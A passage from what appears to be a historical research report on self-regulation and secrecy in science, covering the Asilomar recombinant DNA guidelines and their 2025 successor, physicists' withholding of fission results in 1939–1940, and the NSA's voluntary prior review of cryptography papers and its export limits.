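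The people who produced and interpreted much of this evidence wanted to get on with their research, and some stood to make money. Evidence from UCSF in the patent case shows that one of the laboratory directors discussed payment with both Genentech and Eli Lilly in March 1977, within days of learning that the insulin gene was in an uncertified plasmid. Berg thought the prospect of commercial products eventually made people lose interest in banning the research.

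Political pressure mostly favored stricter regulation. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA over a few years. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* describes one from Senator Edward Kennedy that would have created a commission to license and inspect laboratories and fine violators up to $10,000 a day. The bills lost momentum as scientists lowered their estimates of the danger and the first cloned genes drew attention to the benefits. Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology, also led a lobbying campaign against them. The campaign helped prevent a law, and scientists used many of the same arguments to argue for loosening the guidelines.

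Fredrickson writes in his preface that the strict rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks", because testing whether a recombinant organism was dangerous meant making one. When regulators require proof of safety before relaxing a rule, the rule itself may prevent researchers from obtaining that proof.

On balance, the guidelines were relaxed because of evidence that the danger was lower than first estimated. The estimate fell before most of the rules were loosened, and scientists who had been among the first to urge caution accepted the new one. Regulators in several countries loosened their rules at about the same time, but this does little to settle the matter because it could reflect either shared evidence or fear of falling behind. Commercial interest probably sped up the loosening, but it does not explain why a great deal of later work under weak rules produced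 no known outbreak.

### Would the precautions have stopped a real hazard?

Grace (2015) finds that the people behind Asilomar largely achieved their immediate aims. They obtained an agreement, geneticists developed weakened bacteria, and laboratories widely followed the guidelines. But the feared hazard turned out to be almost non-existent, so the outcome does not show whether the precautions would have contained a dangerous organism.

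To get around this, she imagines that the scientists knew only what they did in 1975, but that recombinant DNA was almost as dangerous as seemed plausible. She thinks their precautions would have helped somewhat in that case. Many biologists had recently entered the field from other disciplines and handled microbes in ways that shocked more experienced colleagues. The new rules forced them to learn safe practices, which would have been useful against any pathogen.

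The biological barrier was less dependable. Grace reports that the weakened *E. coli*, which scientists had believed could not survive in the wild, was less crippled than they thought. NIH had allowed researchers to use simpler laboratories if they used weaker bacteria, so overestimating how weak the bacteria were would also have led it to accept too little physical containment, and the two barriers together would have given much less protection than they appeared to.

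Grace also asks what the scientists would have done if the work had looked much more dangerous in 1975. They could have moved experiments to higher containment levels or prohibited more of them, and they had shown that they could stop a few types of work. She doubts this tells us much about whether they would have closed most of a promising field. Many wanted to continue their experiments and avoid outside regulation, and a significant minority thought nobody should ever constrain science. They might still have stopped if there were strong evidence of danger, but she does not think the outcome is obvious if they had shared only a suspicion of moderate risk.

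Walters defends the caution even in hindsight, because scientists already knew that infectious microbes and tumour viruses could endanger laboratory workers. The case is decent evidence that scientists will accept burdensome rules when the risks are uncertain, but it offers almost none that such rules can contain something truly dangerous.

### Who chose the questions

Baltimore opened the conference by excluding two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and the use of recombinant DNA in weapons. He said the first involved values and politics that would confuse the technical discussion. Yet human genetic engineering was a prominent public concern. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debate in Germany and the United States, cites a 1973 *Medical World News* report that both laymen and scientists were discussing disturbing suggestions about it.

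Sheldon Krimsky objected that the organisers had narrowed the agenda further, to the hazards of experiments that the participants wanted to do. This left out commercial uses and deliberate misuse. Other critics pointed out that the organisers had invited few experts in public health or the environment. NIH counted 16 reporters and four lawyers among the attendees, but most of the rest were scientists with an interest in the work continuing.

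Berg answered that the participants had no control over germ warfare and that the immediate problem was large enough. He and Baltimore believed that the conference succeeded largely because it kept to scientific questions, and they thought the same format would work poorly for a subject such as stem cells, because people disagree more about the ethics than the facts. Their explanation is plausible. In three and a half days, the meeting produced a detailed scheme that a funder could adopt at once, and it is hard to see how the same people could also have settled the future of human heredity.

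The reply does less to justify leaving nobody responsible for the excluded subjects. One working group had warned about military uses and recommended an international treaty to ban them, so at least some participants thought they could address the subject. Within a decade, human genetic engineering came up again as gene therapy, and NIH assigned it to the RAC, a committee it had created to control laboratory hazards. Choosing a manageable question was sensible, but it let the people with most to gain from the research decide which risks to consider.

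The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, imposed a moratorium on recombinant DNA research and set up an experimentation review board made up mostly of non-scientists. It lifted the moratorium early in 1977 after a rancorous debate. That March the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, went to Washington to complain that the National Academy of Sciences had not invited him to its meeting on how to govern the research. Several other local governments also imposed moratoria.

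Many scientists had feared that outsiders would shut the work down. In Cambridge, non-scientists with no stake in the experiments took part in the decision and reached much the same conclusion as the scientists, that research should continue under oversight. Cambridge was a single case, and conditions there were favourable because the university city had many well-informed residents and NIH had already written detailed rules. Still, it shows that public involvement need not lead to a permanent ban.

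### The 2025 meeting

Asilomar became a model for later attempts at self-regulation, including a set of AI principles in 2017. In February 2025, about 300 people from 25 countries met there for *The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology*. The organisers invited artists, social scientists, early-career researchers and indigenous organisations as well as biologists, officials and companies. They also included much of what the first conference had left out. One of the five themes was pathogens and bioweapons, and others covered AI, synthetic cells (including mirror life) and engineered organisms outside the laboratory.

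The last of these themes reflects a change since 1976, when NIH prohibited release. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* mentions engineered nitrogen-fixing bacteria now used on millions of acres of American farmland. Participants discussed a scale of environmental safety levels for organisms released deliberately, which are no longer meant to be contained in the old sense.

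The meeting produced no joint statement. Over the next three months, groups of participants drafted 27 documents called "entreaties", and the organisers published each one that at least a tenth of attendees endorsed. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* gives the minimum as 30 people. A document could therefore appear under the meeting's name without the support of most attendees.

None of the 2025 entreaties binds anyone, including the people who signed them. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) contrasts them with the first conference's statement using a distinction from the philosophy of language between commissives, which commit the speaker to something, as a promise does, and directives, which try to get someone else to act. On this account, the scientists of 1975 bound themselves and NIH could turn their commitment into rules, but the 2025 entreaties are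 requests and contain no commitment for a regulator to ratify.

The contrast is useful but a little too sharp. The 1975 statement was only a guide for individual scientists until funders adopted it. Much of its influence came from its detail, because NIH could attach a list of experiments and laboratory conditions to a grant whether or not the statement's authors had promised anything. A sufficiently precise appeal could be used in the same way. One such appeal, on AI and biotechnology, suggests tiers of access to biological data, modelled on laboratory safety levels, with tighter controls for AI models that pose more risk.

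The case of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, gave reason to doubt that tiers would be enough. Its developers had left the genomes of viruses that infect humans out of the training data. Within a month of publication, Rice University reports, a user had put the missing data back and posted the altered model online. Developers who publish a model give up the kind of control a laboratory has when it keeps a bacterium behind an airlock.

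Wider participation did not satisfy those who objected to self-regulation in principle. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reported an open statement, issued during the meeting, that challenged the democratic legitimacy of any resulting policy proposals. The objection would be stronger if the entreaties were rules. To use one, a government or funder would have to write the rule, decide whom it covered and find a way to enforce it.

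## Withholding results from publication: nuclear fission, 1939–1940

The biologists who called for a halt in 1974 could appeal publicly because the technique was already known. Physicists who want to hide a result have the harder task of persuading everyone who might publish it without drawing attention to it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany soon after Hitler took office in 1933, tried to do this for nuclear fission. His attempt in 1939 collapsed within weeks, but another succeeded in 1940, after war had broken out in Europe and American journals had agreed to cooperate.

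### Why one measurement mattered

Fission is the splitting of an atomic nucleus into smaller ones, which releases energy. In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons, the uncharged particles in nuclei, could split uranium. A single fission releases too little energy to be useful. But if it also releases neutrons, these can split more nuclei, which release more neutrons, in a chain reaction. If every fission caused two more, the number of fissions would double at each step. After 80 steps it would be about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

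In practice, many neutrons escape, or nuclei absorb them without splitting. Suppose each fission releases *ν* neutrons and a fraction *p* of them cause another fission. The reaction sustains itself only if *ν* × *p* is at least 1. At least half the neutrons must therefore cause another fission if *ν* is 2, but only about 29% must do so if *ν* is 3.5.

In March 1939 physicists at Columbia University in New York estimated *ν*, the average number of neutrons released per fission, at about two, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. A group in Paris soon put it between three and four, which made one look likely. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), gives the true value as about 2.5 and notes that few laboratories could have done the experiment and only those two were attempting it. Anyone who had heard of fission could think of a chain reaction, but the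 two groups could have kept the value of *ν* secret for a short time.

### The attempt of 1939

Szilard had conceived of a chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of a process that could produce one. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. British physicists were unenthusiastic about the proposal, and some suspected that he wanted to profit from his patent. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, defends their scepticism in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), since no experiment then supported Szilard's speculations.

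When Szilard heard about fission in January 1939, he asked his colleague Isidor Rabi to urge secrecy on Enrico Fermi, Columbia's leading nuclear physicist. Fermi replied "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, he said a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi answered that 10 per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

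On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the Paris group. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, suggested that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject, and promised to cable if his colleagues in New York agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own work on fission and did not mention secrecy, so the French had good reason to expect him to publish. When weeks passed without a cable, the French group assumed that Szilard had dropped the plan, and on 18 March *Nature* printed their report that fission releases neutrons.

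The Columbia physicists had meanwhile found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and arranged a delay.

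News of the French report reopened the argument. Fermi said there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He argued that if the Americans did not publish, Joliot-Curie would have to stop publishing too, because they could read his results and he could not read theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department.

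While Pegram deliberated, Szilard's friends recruited other laboratories. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist, cabled a detailed proposal to a friend in the Paris group. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, as did a group in Washington that was also studying neutrons from uranium. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, joined too.

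The French answered around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable" but came too late, because an American news service had already publicised the Washington group's work. Szilard explained that this work concerned a different and harmless effect, neutrons emitted some seconds after fission. Joliot-Curie replied that he favoured publishing at once. On 7 April his group sent its estimate of *ν* to *Nature*, and the journal published it on 22 April.

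Pegram had by then decided to let the Columbia papers appear. According to Szilard, this was partly because Rabi had found that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, already knew the results, and Rabi had concluded that they were leaking. But Szilard himself had told Goldhaber and sworn him to secrecy.

The agreement eroded after about a month, although nobody thought the danger had lessened. Many physicists were convinced by the French figure that chain reactions were a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government, and in Germany scientists wrote separately to the education ministry and the War Office. By the end of April the Germans had a secret fission project.

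It is harder to say how much longer silence would have delayed them. In *Nuclear Fission*, Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) found that the possibility of a bomb was common knowledge in 1939, although most nuclear physicists thought it too distant to examine carefully. The French estimate probably sped up official interest, but German physicists already knew enough to measure *ν* themselves.

### Reasons for publishing

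Joliot-Curie believed in an international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle. His group also had practical reasons to publish. They hoped to develop nuclear power and might have had trouble raising money if someone else had announced the discoveries first. Weisskopf's scheme would have recorded their priority, but only publication would have impressed a funder in 1939. The group also doubted that every laboratory would keep to the pact, which as far as they knew was the project of two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks they might have found the pact more plausible if Fermi, Niels Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

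Bohr, the Danish physicist who helped found quantum theory, argued for openness on principle. Ord (2022) reports in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that he thought science had to be completely open and rise above national disputes, and saw secrecy as a grave threat to that ideal. On practical grounds, he also doubted that physicists could keep important results from military experts when so much was already public. He nevertheless agreed to cooperate, and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen not to publish without consulting him.

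Ord observes that Fermi and Joliot-Curie had a conflict of interest because they wanted to publish their own hard-won discoveries. This does not make their arguments wrong. Nobody had yet seriously considered separating enough uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions easily, to make a bomb. People imagined a device containing tons of ordinary uranium, and the French were right that such a bomb was unlikely. But they mistakenly treated the designs people had thought of by April 1939 as the only ones possible, while Szilard argued for delay because other designs might be possible.

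### The arrangement of 1940

After war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. The US government had set up a small uranium committee after President Roosevelt received a letter that Szilard had drafted and Albert Einstein had signed. When Szilard raised secrecy at the committee's meeting on 27 April 1940, only an admiral attending as an observer responded, suggesting that the physicists censor themselves.

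Szilard had already begun withholding his own work. In February he sent the *Physical Review* a paper concluding that uranium and carbon could probably sustain a chain reaction, and asked for a delay. Madeline Mitchell, the publications manager, confirmed that her office would hold the manuscript until he released it. He also used the paper to put pressure on Washington, proposing to publish it unless the government asked him not to and took some action on the research. Einstein passed on the warning in a letter that reached Roosevelt.

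In April Szilard persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to withhold his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof. Szilard recognised that this was a sacrifice for a physicist who was not yet established, and suggested a special fund to pay such people extra.

Anderson and Fermi had meanwhile measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which would determine whether a reactor could use it. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, but this time Pegram asked him to withhold it. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that neutrons would turn uranium-238, the most common form of uranium, into a new element that would itself undergo fission. The element, plutonium, was later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Turner agreed to delay publishing his paper.

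On 15 June the *Physical Review* published a related result, in a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley. They reported making neptunium, the first step towards plutonium, but had not seen the connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested, and the episode helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin win support for a general system.

Breit, who had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, raised the matter at a meeting of its research council. Weart dates the meeting to around the beginning of June, while Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account of 1945, dates it to April. The council created a publications committee, and Breit chaired its uranium subcommittee. He asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His group circulated each paper by mail for comment,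 released the harmless ones, and restricted the others to a limited number of researchers. Authors could expect restricted papers to be published later, with the original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. According to APS News (2024), papers on the discovery of plutonium were not published until 1946.

Weart reports that within a few weeks this system covered all American fission research, without government participation. The war had changed people's minds. Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the procedure six months earlier but now felt the country was "essentially on a war basis". Germany was defeating France at the time, and the Paris physicists who escaped took their work to England, so the group that had refused in 1939 was no longer competing to publish.

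Breit's method was also better because it needed the cooperation of only the editors of a few journals, through which almost every American paper had to pass. Szilard had needed a promise from every laboratory, and his effort failed when one refused. Under Breit's system, an author who withheld a result could be fairly confident that an American competitor would not publish it first.

### Did secrecy mislead the Germans?

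Most accounts of the benefit of withholding results concern the figure for how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they are more likely to cause fission. Graphite, a form of carbon, is suitable only if it absorbs very few neutrons. Physicists express absorption as a cross section, the effective target area that a nucleus presents to a neutron, measured here in millibarns (1 millibarn is 10⁻²⁷ square centimetres).

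Pegram had Fermi withhold a figure of 3.0 millibarns for carbon's neutron absorption cross section. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, in Heidelberg, measured 9.2 for the best German graphite and calculated 7.5 for carbon itself. A German colleague had worked out that no chain reaction was possible above 7.8. Bothe advised against graphite, and the German project relied on heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart suggests that publication of Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

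In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute the usual story of Bothe's error. Using modern data, they recalculated the absorption of his graphite as 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 to 5.5 for the American graphites. The German graphite did absorb more neutrons, because it contained more boron, a strong neutron absorber. Wilhelm Hanle, in Göttingen, detected the boron within months. In a February 1942 review, the German army acknowledged the impurities but judged it "practically impossible" to make purer carbon. Imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, had ended in January 1940, and German industry was short of coke of any kind for making steel.

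The Americans came close to giving up on graphite too. Park and colleagues credit the Americans' success to unusually pure coke from a Pennsylvania oil company, hotter furnaces, and a wartime priority that let them take over a manufacturer's production. The secret figure was also partly luck, because Fermi's method had an error that probably hid the impurities in his graphite. When physicists repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9.

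This is strong evidence that publishing one number would not have given Germany a graphite reactor. It is weaker evidence that the number was worthless. If the figure of 3.0 had been in print before Bothe's experiment, he would have had a reason to suspect impurities in his graphite instead of carbon itself. The Germans might then have looked harder for a purer source while their army was still interested, though they would still have needed hundreds of tons of it.

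Historians also doubt that graphite determined the outcome of the German project. According to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, most see the secretly recorded conversations of captured German physicists as support for Mark Walker's view that Germany had no Manhattan Project because its officials and scientists thought a bomb could not be ready in time for the war. MIRI's *New report*, a summary of Katja Grace's study of Szilard, concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may have made little difference because the project was far behind for unrelated reasons.

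Withholding the plutonium paper gained even less time. Ord reports that German physicists worked out the idea for themselves in July 1940, within about two months of Turner's letter to Szilard. But they lacked a neutron source strong enough to make the element.

Secrecy may have done more to protect reactor design. Szilard realised in July 1939 that lumps of uranium spaced through the moderator in a lattice would work much better than a uniform mixture. The Germans mostly tested uranium in layers and did not try a lattice until February 1945. Soviet physicists considered only uniform mixtures until 1943, when spies reported that the Americans and British were building reactors with natural uranium. Knowing that a solution existed helped them nearly as much as having the design would have, because they then found the lattice almost immediately.

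### Unread papers and missing names

Publication did not guarantee that a rival would notice a result, and a published result is most dangerous when someone already knows what to look for. Soviet physicists published their measurements of graphite and heavy water as moderators in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and Ord finds no sign that the countries that needed the measurements noticed them. The Soviets discovered the significance of the neptunium letter only three years after it appeared, once espionage had alerted them to plutonium.

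According to Ord, Soviet physicists inferred in 1940 that the United States must be working on a bomb because well-known names had disappeared from the journals. The bookseller JF Ptak Science Books quotes Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet project's leader, as recalling that after two Soviet physicists published a discovery about fission, "the complete lack of any American response" helped to convince the Soviets that an American project existed.

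The censorship was hardly a secret. During the war, TIME reported on the "voluntary censorship" of scientific journals and noted that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it came out once a month instead of twice. Breit's committee could hide what American physicists had found, but not the fact that they had stopped publishing on the subject. It might have disguised the gap by having them publish harmless papers on other subjects, but that would have taken up the time of people the project needed.

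### From self-censorship to classification and espionage

The physicists' regime under Breit held until the government gradually took it over. Wellerstein describes a progression from individual self-censorship to control by journals, then to government secrecy under civilian scientists, and finally to military secrecy by 1943. The people who built the early stages expected them to be temporary, and even military planners thought most of the secrecy would end soon after the war.

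Officials in the new system treated two of its founders, Szilard and Fermi, as security risks. In spring 1940 the chairman of the uranium committee wanted to leave them out of a meeting because the subject was secret. That August, according to The New York Review of Books, a military intelligence officer advised against employing either man on secret work, wrongly calling Fermi "undoubtedly a Fascist" and Szilard "very pro-German".

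Officials also restricted what researchers could tell one another. Harold Urey, who was studying how to separate uranium-235, was ordered not to discuss the prospects for this with Fermi and Szilard. Szilard believed this was why the Americans didn't realise they could obtain enough uranium-235 for a bomb until British colleagues told them. He had a grievance, but his claim has some support. Ord writes that the American programme overlooked the workable design for a uranium-235 bomb for two years, until the British explained it. Part of that delay was due to mismanagement, since the committee's chairman had filed the crucial British report without showing it to his scientists.

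John Cairncross, a British official recruited by the Soviets, had given them a summary of the same report by September 1941, about when American scientists learned of its contents. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the British project and then at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, later supplied detailed designs for the plutonium bomb. In 1944 the head of the Soviet project said his latest batch of stolen documents ran to about 3,000 pages. Ord cites estimates that spying saved the Soviets one or two years.

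Withholding papers keeps information from people who rely on journals, but it cannot stop leaks by the thousands of employees with whom a bomb project has to share its results. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, told President Truman in September 1945 that the country could not keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists. He preferred international control of atomic energy, which the United States formally proposed in 1946.

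The army published Smyth's report to set out what scientists could discuss. The first printing included a sentence about reactor poisoning, a build-up of neutron-absorbing material that can stop a reactor. Censors removed the sentence from the second printing, but Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

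## Prior review and export licences: cryptography since 1977

Gregory Breit's committee could keep fission papers out of the journals in 1940 because most of the authors had come to want secrecy. In 1977 the US National Security Agency (NSA) wanted similar control over papers on cryptography, the design of codes and ciphers, but most of the people writing them saw no reason to stop and resisted containment.

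### Public keys and the NSA's fears

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, the piece of information that scrambles and unscrambles them. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way to avoid this, called public-key cryptography. Each person has two keys, one public and one private. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message to its owner, but only the private key will decrypt it, so strangers can communicate securely without a courier to deliver a shared key.

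Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a practical method, RSA, the next year. Landau explains in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that RSA relies on two prime numbers being easy to multiply but hard to recover from their product. The recipient chooses primes *p* and *q* and publishes their product, *n*, with a number *a* that shares no factor with (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). To send a number *m* smaller than *n*, the sender raises it to the power *a*, divides by *n* and transmits the remainder. The recipient recovers *m* by doing the same to that remainder with a private exponent, *x*, chosen so that *ax* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

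If the primes are 3 and 11, *n* is 33, and the recipient could use 3 for *a* and 7 for *x*. The sender encrypts 4 as 31, the remainder when 4³ = 64 is divided by 33. The recipient raises 31 to the power 7, divides by 33, and gets a remainder of 4. An eavesdropper can easily factor 33 into 3 and 11 and then work out *x*, but factoring a typical 100-digit number was practically impossible when Landau wrote in the early 1980s.

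According to Bomgardner's essay *Non-Secret Encryption*, written for the NSA's history centre, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British codebreaking agency, had already worked out the ideas behind public-key cryptography by 1974. GCHQ and its staff kept the work secret until 1997, but outsiders made the same discoveries within about three years of GCHQ's.

The NSA's codebreakers had a lot to lose. Kahn (1979) recalls in *Cryptology Goes Public* that the Allies read large parts of Germany's high-level military traffic during the Second World War and hid the fact for nearly 30 years afterwards. When a German veteran asked at a 1978 conference why the Allies had not won sooner if they could read so much, an American historian answered that they had won sooner than they otherwise would have.

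Officials feared that foreign governments would adopt ciphers the NSA could not break, or would notice weaknesses in the ones they already used. They also thought published research might help others attack American codes. In *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, a paper for a National Academy of Sciences panel, Wallerstein (1982) attributes much of this last worry to how long the equipment stayed in use. Some machines dated from soon after the war, and the NSA was designing codes to last until 2030.

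Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director in July 1977, was puzzled that academics were interested in cryptography. He later told *Stanford Magazine* (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014) that the only early buyers of encryption apart from governments were drug dealers. When he went to California to ask the researchers why, he learned that they wanted to protect commercial computer systems, a problem his agency had not yet noticed.

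### A letter, two secrecy orders and some grants

The month Inman took over, a man named J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. He warned that federal arms-export regulations covered cryptography, and that the IEEE and its authors could be prosecuted for publishing papers on it. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters for *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency disowned the letter, and a Senate committee found that he had acted on his own initiative.

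The letter had some effect anyway. On the advice of MIT's lawyers, Rivest stopped sending out copies of the RSA paper for a while, although about 7,000 people had asked for one. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal. He told Hellman that the university would defend him if he was prosecuted, but that "we can't go to jail for you". Two of Hellman's graduate students were due to present papers, and the lawyer thought a long court case would be harder on them than on a tenured professor. In October Hellman gave their talks while they stood on stage with him, and nobody was prosecuted.

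Corrigan-Gibbs reports that Hellman had earlier asked the NSA which research he should avoid, and the agency's staff would not tell him. Paul Berg's committee had been able to publish a list of the experiments it wanted biologists to defer. Foreign governments might have learned from a similar NSA list which ciphers the agency could break, so the agency was asking researchers for restraint without saying what to avoid.

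The government used a stronger legal power in 1978. The University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee had applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by its professor George Davida, and about six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret. If he disclosed its principles to anyone except federal agents, he risked a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order gave no reason, no end date and no means of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler they planned to sell. Both orders caused a public outcry, and officials lifted them before the end of the year.

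The argument over research grants went on longer. In 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF) agreed to show the NSA any proposals on cryptography, but said it would ignore unexplained objections. In 1980 Inman objected to proposals from Adleman and Rivest, saying that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security. He suggested that the NSA fund them instead, but Adleman feared that the agency would then classify his work. The White House eventually decided that both agencies could fund such research.

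Adleman's NSF grant of December 1980 came with a new condition that he report any results that might need classification and, if the NSF wanted to review them, delay publication for up to 60 days. MIT objected to the same wording for Rivest. It considered the clause unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment, and it negotiated a different one.

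Checking grant proposals was a poor way to catch dangerous results. The NSA had approved an earlier NSF grant that Rivest then used to develop RSA. According to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, the proposal was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". Rivest had not yet discovered RSA when he applied, so he could hardly have described it in the proposal.

### How the voluntary review worked

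Inman's first choice was legislation. NSA lawyers drafted a bill for a board that could restrict sensitive papers for up to five years, but Congress showed no interest. Existing law gave him little power to restrict papers. By 1980, according to Technology's Stories' *Regulating Contested Reality*, the Justice Department had concluded that the arms-export rules were unconstitutional when applied to publications. In a 1979 speech, the first in public by an NSA director, Inman acknowledged that some people thought the government had too much power over private cryptography, but said his own concern was that it had "too little".

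He also asked for talks with academics. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF money. Eight members came from academia and the ninth was the NSA's general counsel. The academics did not seek security clearances, so they could not judge how much secrecy was needed, and they took it as a working assumption that some was. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they were unsure it was justified and partly because they thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme. Their choice was not entirely free, because the NSA had let them know that it might ask Congress for compulsory powers.

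In early 1981 the group recommended a trial, which Landau says was to last two years. It worked as follows.

1. The NSA consulted the technical societies and announced which areas of research it wanted to see.
2. Authors who chose to take part sent the NSA their manuscript when they submitted it to a journal.
3. The NSA returned it promptly with any request for changes, deletions or delay, and explained its reasons as far as it could.
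4. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two of them chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser.
5. The author and the journal decided whether to comply.

The panel's members would have high-level clearances, so they could see the secret reasons behind a request. But according to Landau, the NSA did not have to accept their advice. Wallerstein is clear that authors and publishers did not have to accept the NSA's opinion either.

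Davida cast the group's only vote against and wrote a minority report. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He expected a voluntary scheme to become a step towards a compulsory one, and thought the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary. He also believed that withholding results would damage the field and that the public would gain far more from open research than the NSA would lose. He wrote that the agency should do its job "in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others".

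An NSF advisory panel sided with him in July 1981, calling the review "unnecessary, unprecedented" and likely to drive American researchers from the front of the field. The American Mathematical Society publicised the NSA's request without endorsing it. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) encouraged authors to submit papers for review but did not ask whether they had.

### What the review achieved

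By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It judged that only two had implications for national security, and in both cases it reached an agreement that satisfied everyone involved. Landau's early count of 35 papers also includes two for which the NSA suggested "minor changes". Nobody recorded how many authors skipped the review, but the field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so the NSA must have seen a good share of them.

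Davida's fear of compulsion did not come true. In ACM (1994), a panel convened by the association reported that the review had had no long-term chilling effect and that academics did not feel imposed upon, though some authors had withheld papers at the NSA's request. The NSA occasionally took the researchers' side. Shamir and two colleagues in Israel had invented a way to prove one's identity without revealing any of the secret information behind it. According to Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*, they had publicised it at conferences. When the US government put a secrecy order on their patent application, the NSA apparently helped to get it lifted, and Shamir thanked the agency.

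Despite these figures, NSA officials worried that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough might slip through, and that this would become more likely as private companies drew more people into the field. They also disliked having the security review run at the same time as the journal's, presumably because referees would read a sensitive paper before the NSA had decided what to do about it.

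Wallerstein doubted that other sciences could easily copy the model. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another. The reviewing agency used cryptography itself, so its staff could tell quickly whether a paper mattered, and very few papers did. A government office reviewing all of biology or computer science would face thousands of authors it did not know and many papers whose uses it could not foresee.

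Cryptography soon lost these features too. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that people used the review for about a decade, until it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography exploded. The ACM panel, however, described it as still running in 1994, and the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) repeated this, citing the panel. The accounts are compatible if the NSA kept accepting papers after most authors had stopped sending them. No one seems to have announced the end of the scheme. It eroded because the field outgrew it, not because anyone had found that open research was harmless to intelligence.

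### Forty-bit keys and the Clipper chip

The review dealt with papers, while products fell under export law, which gave the government much firmer control. In the early 1990s most encryption software and hardware was on the US Munitions List, along with weapons, and a company needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. The NSA advised on each decision. The main exception was for weak products, generally those with keys of no more than 40 bits.

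A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion. Each extra bit doubles the number, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. A codebreaker who cannot find a flaw in the cipher can still try every key, so key length sets an upper limit on the protection. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used idle computers to find the 40-bit key to a transaction made with the export version of the Netscape web browser in eight days. Presumably an intelligence agency could do it much faster, which was the purpose of the 40-bit export limit, but by then a well-equipped criminal could too.

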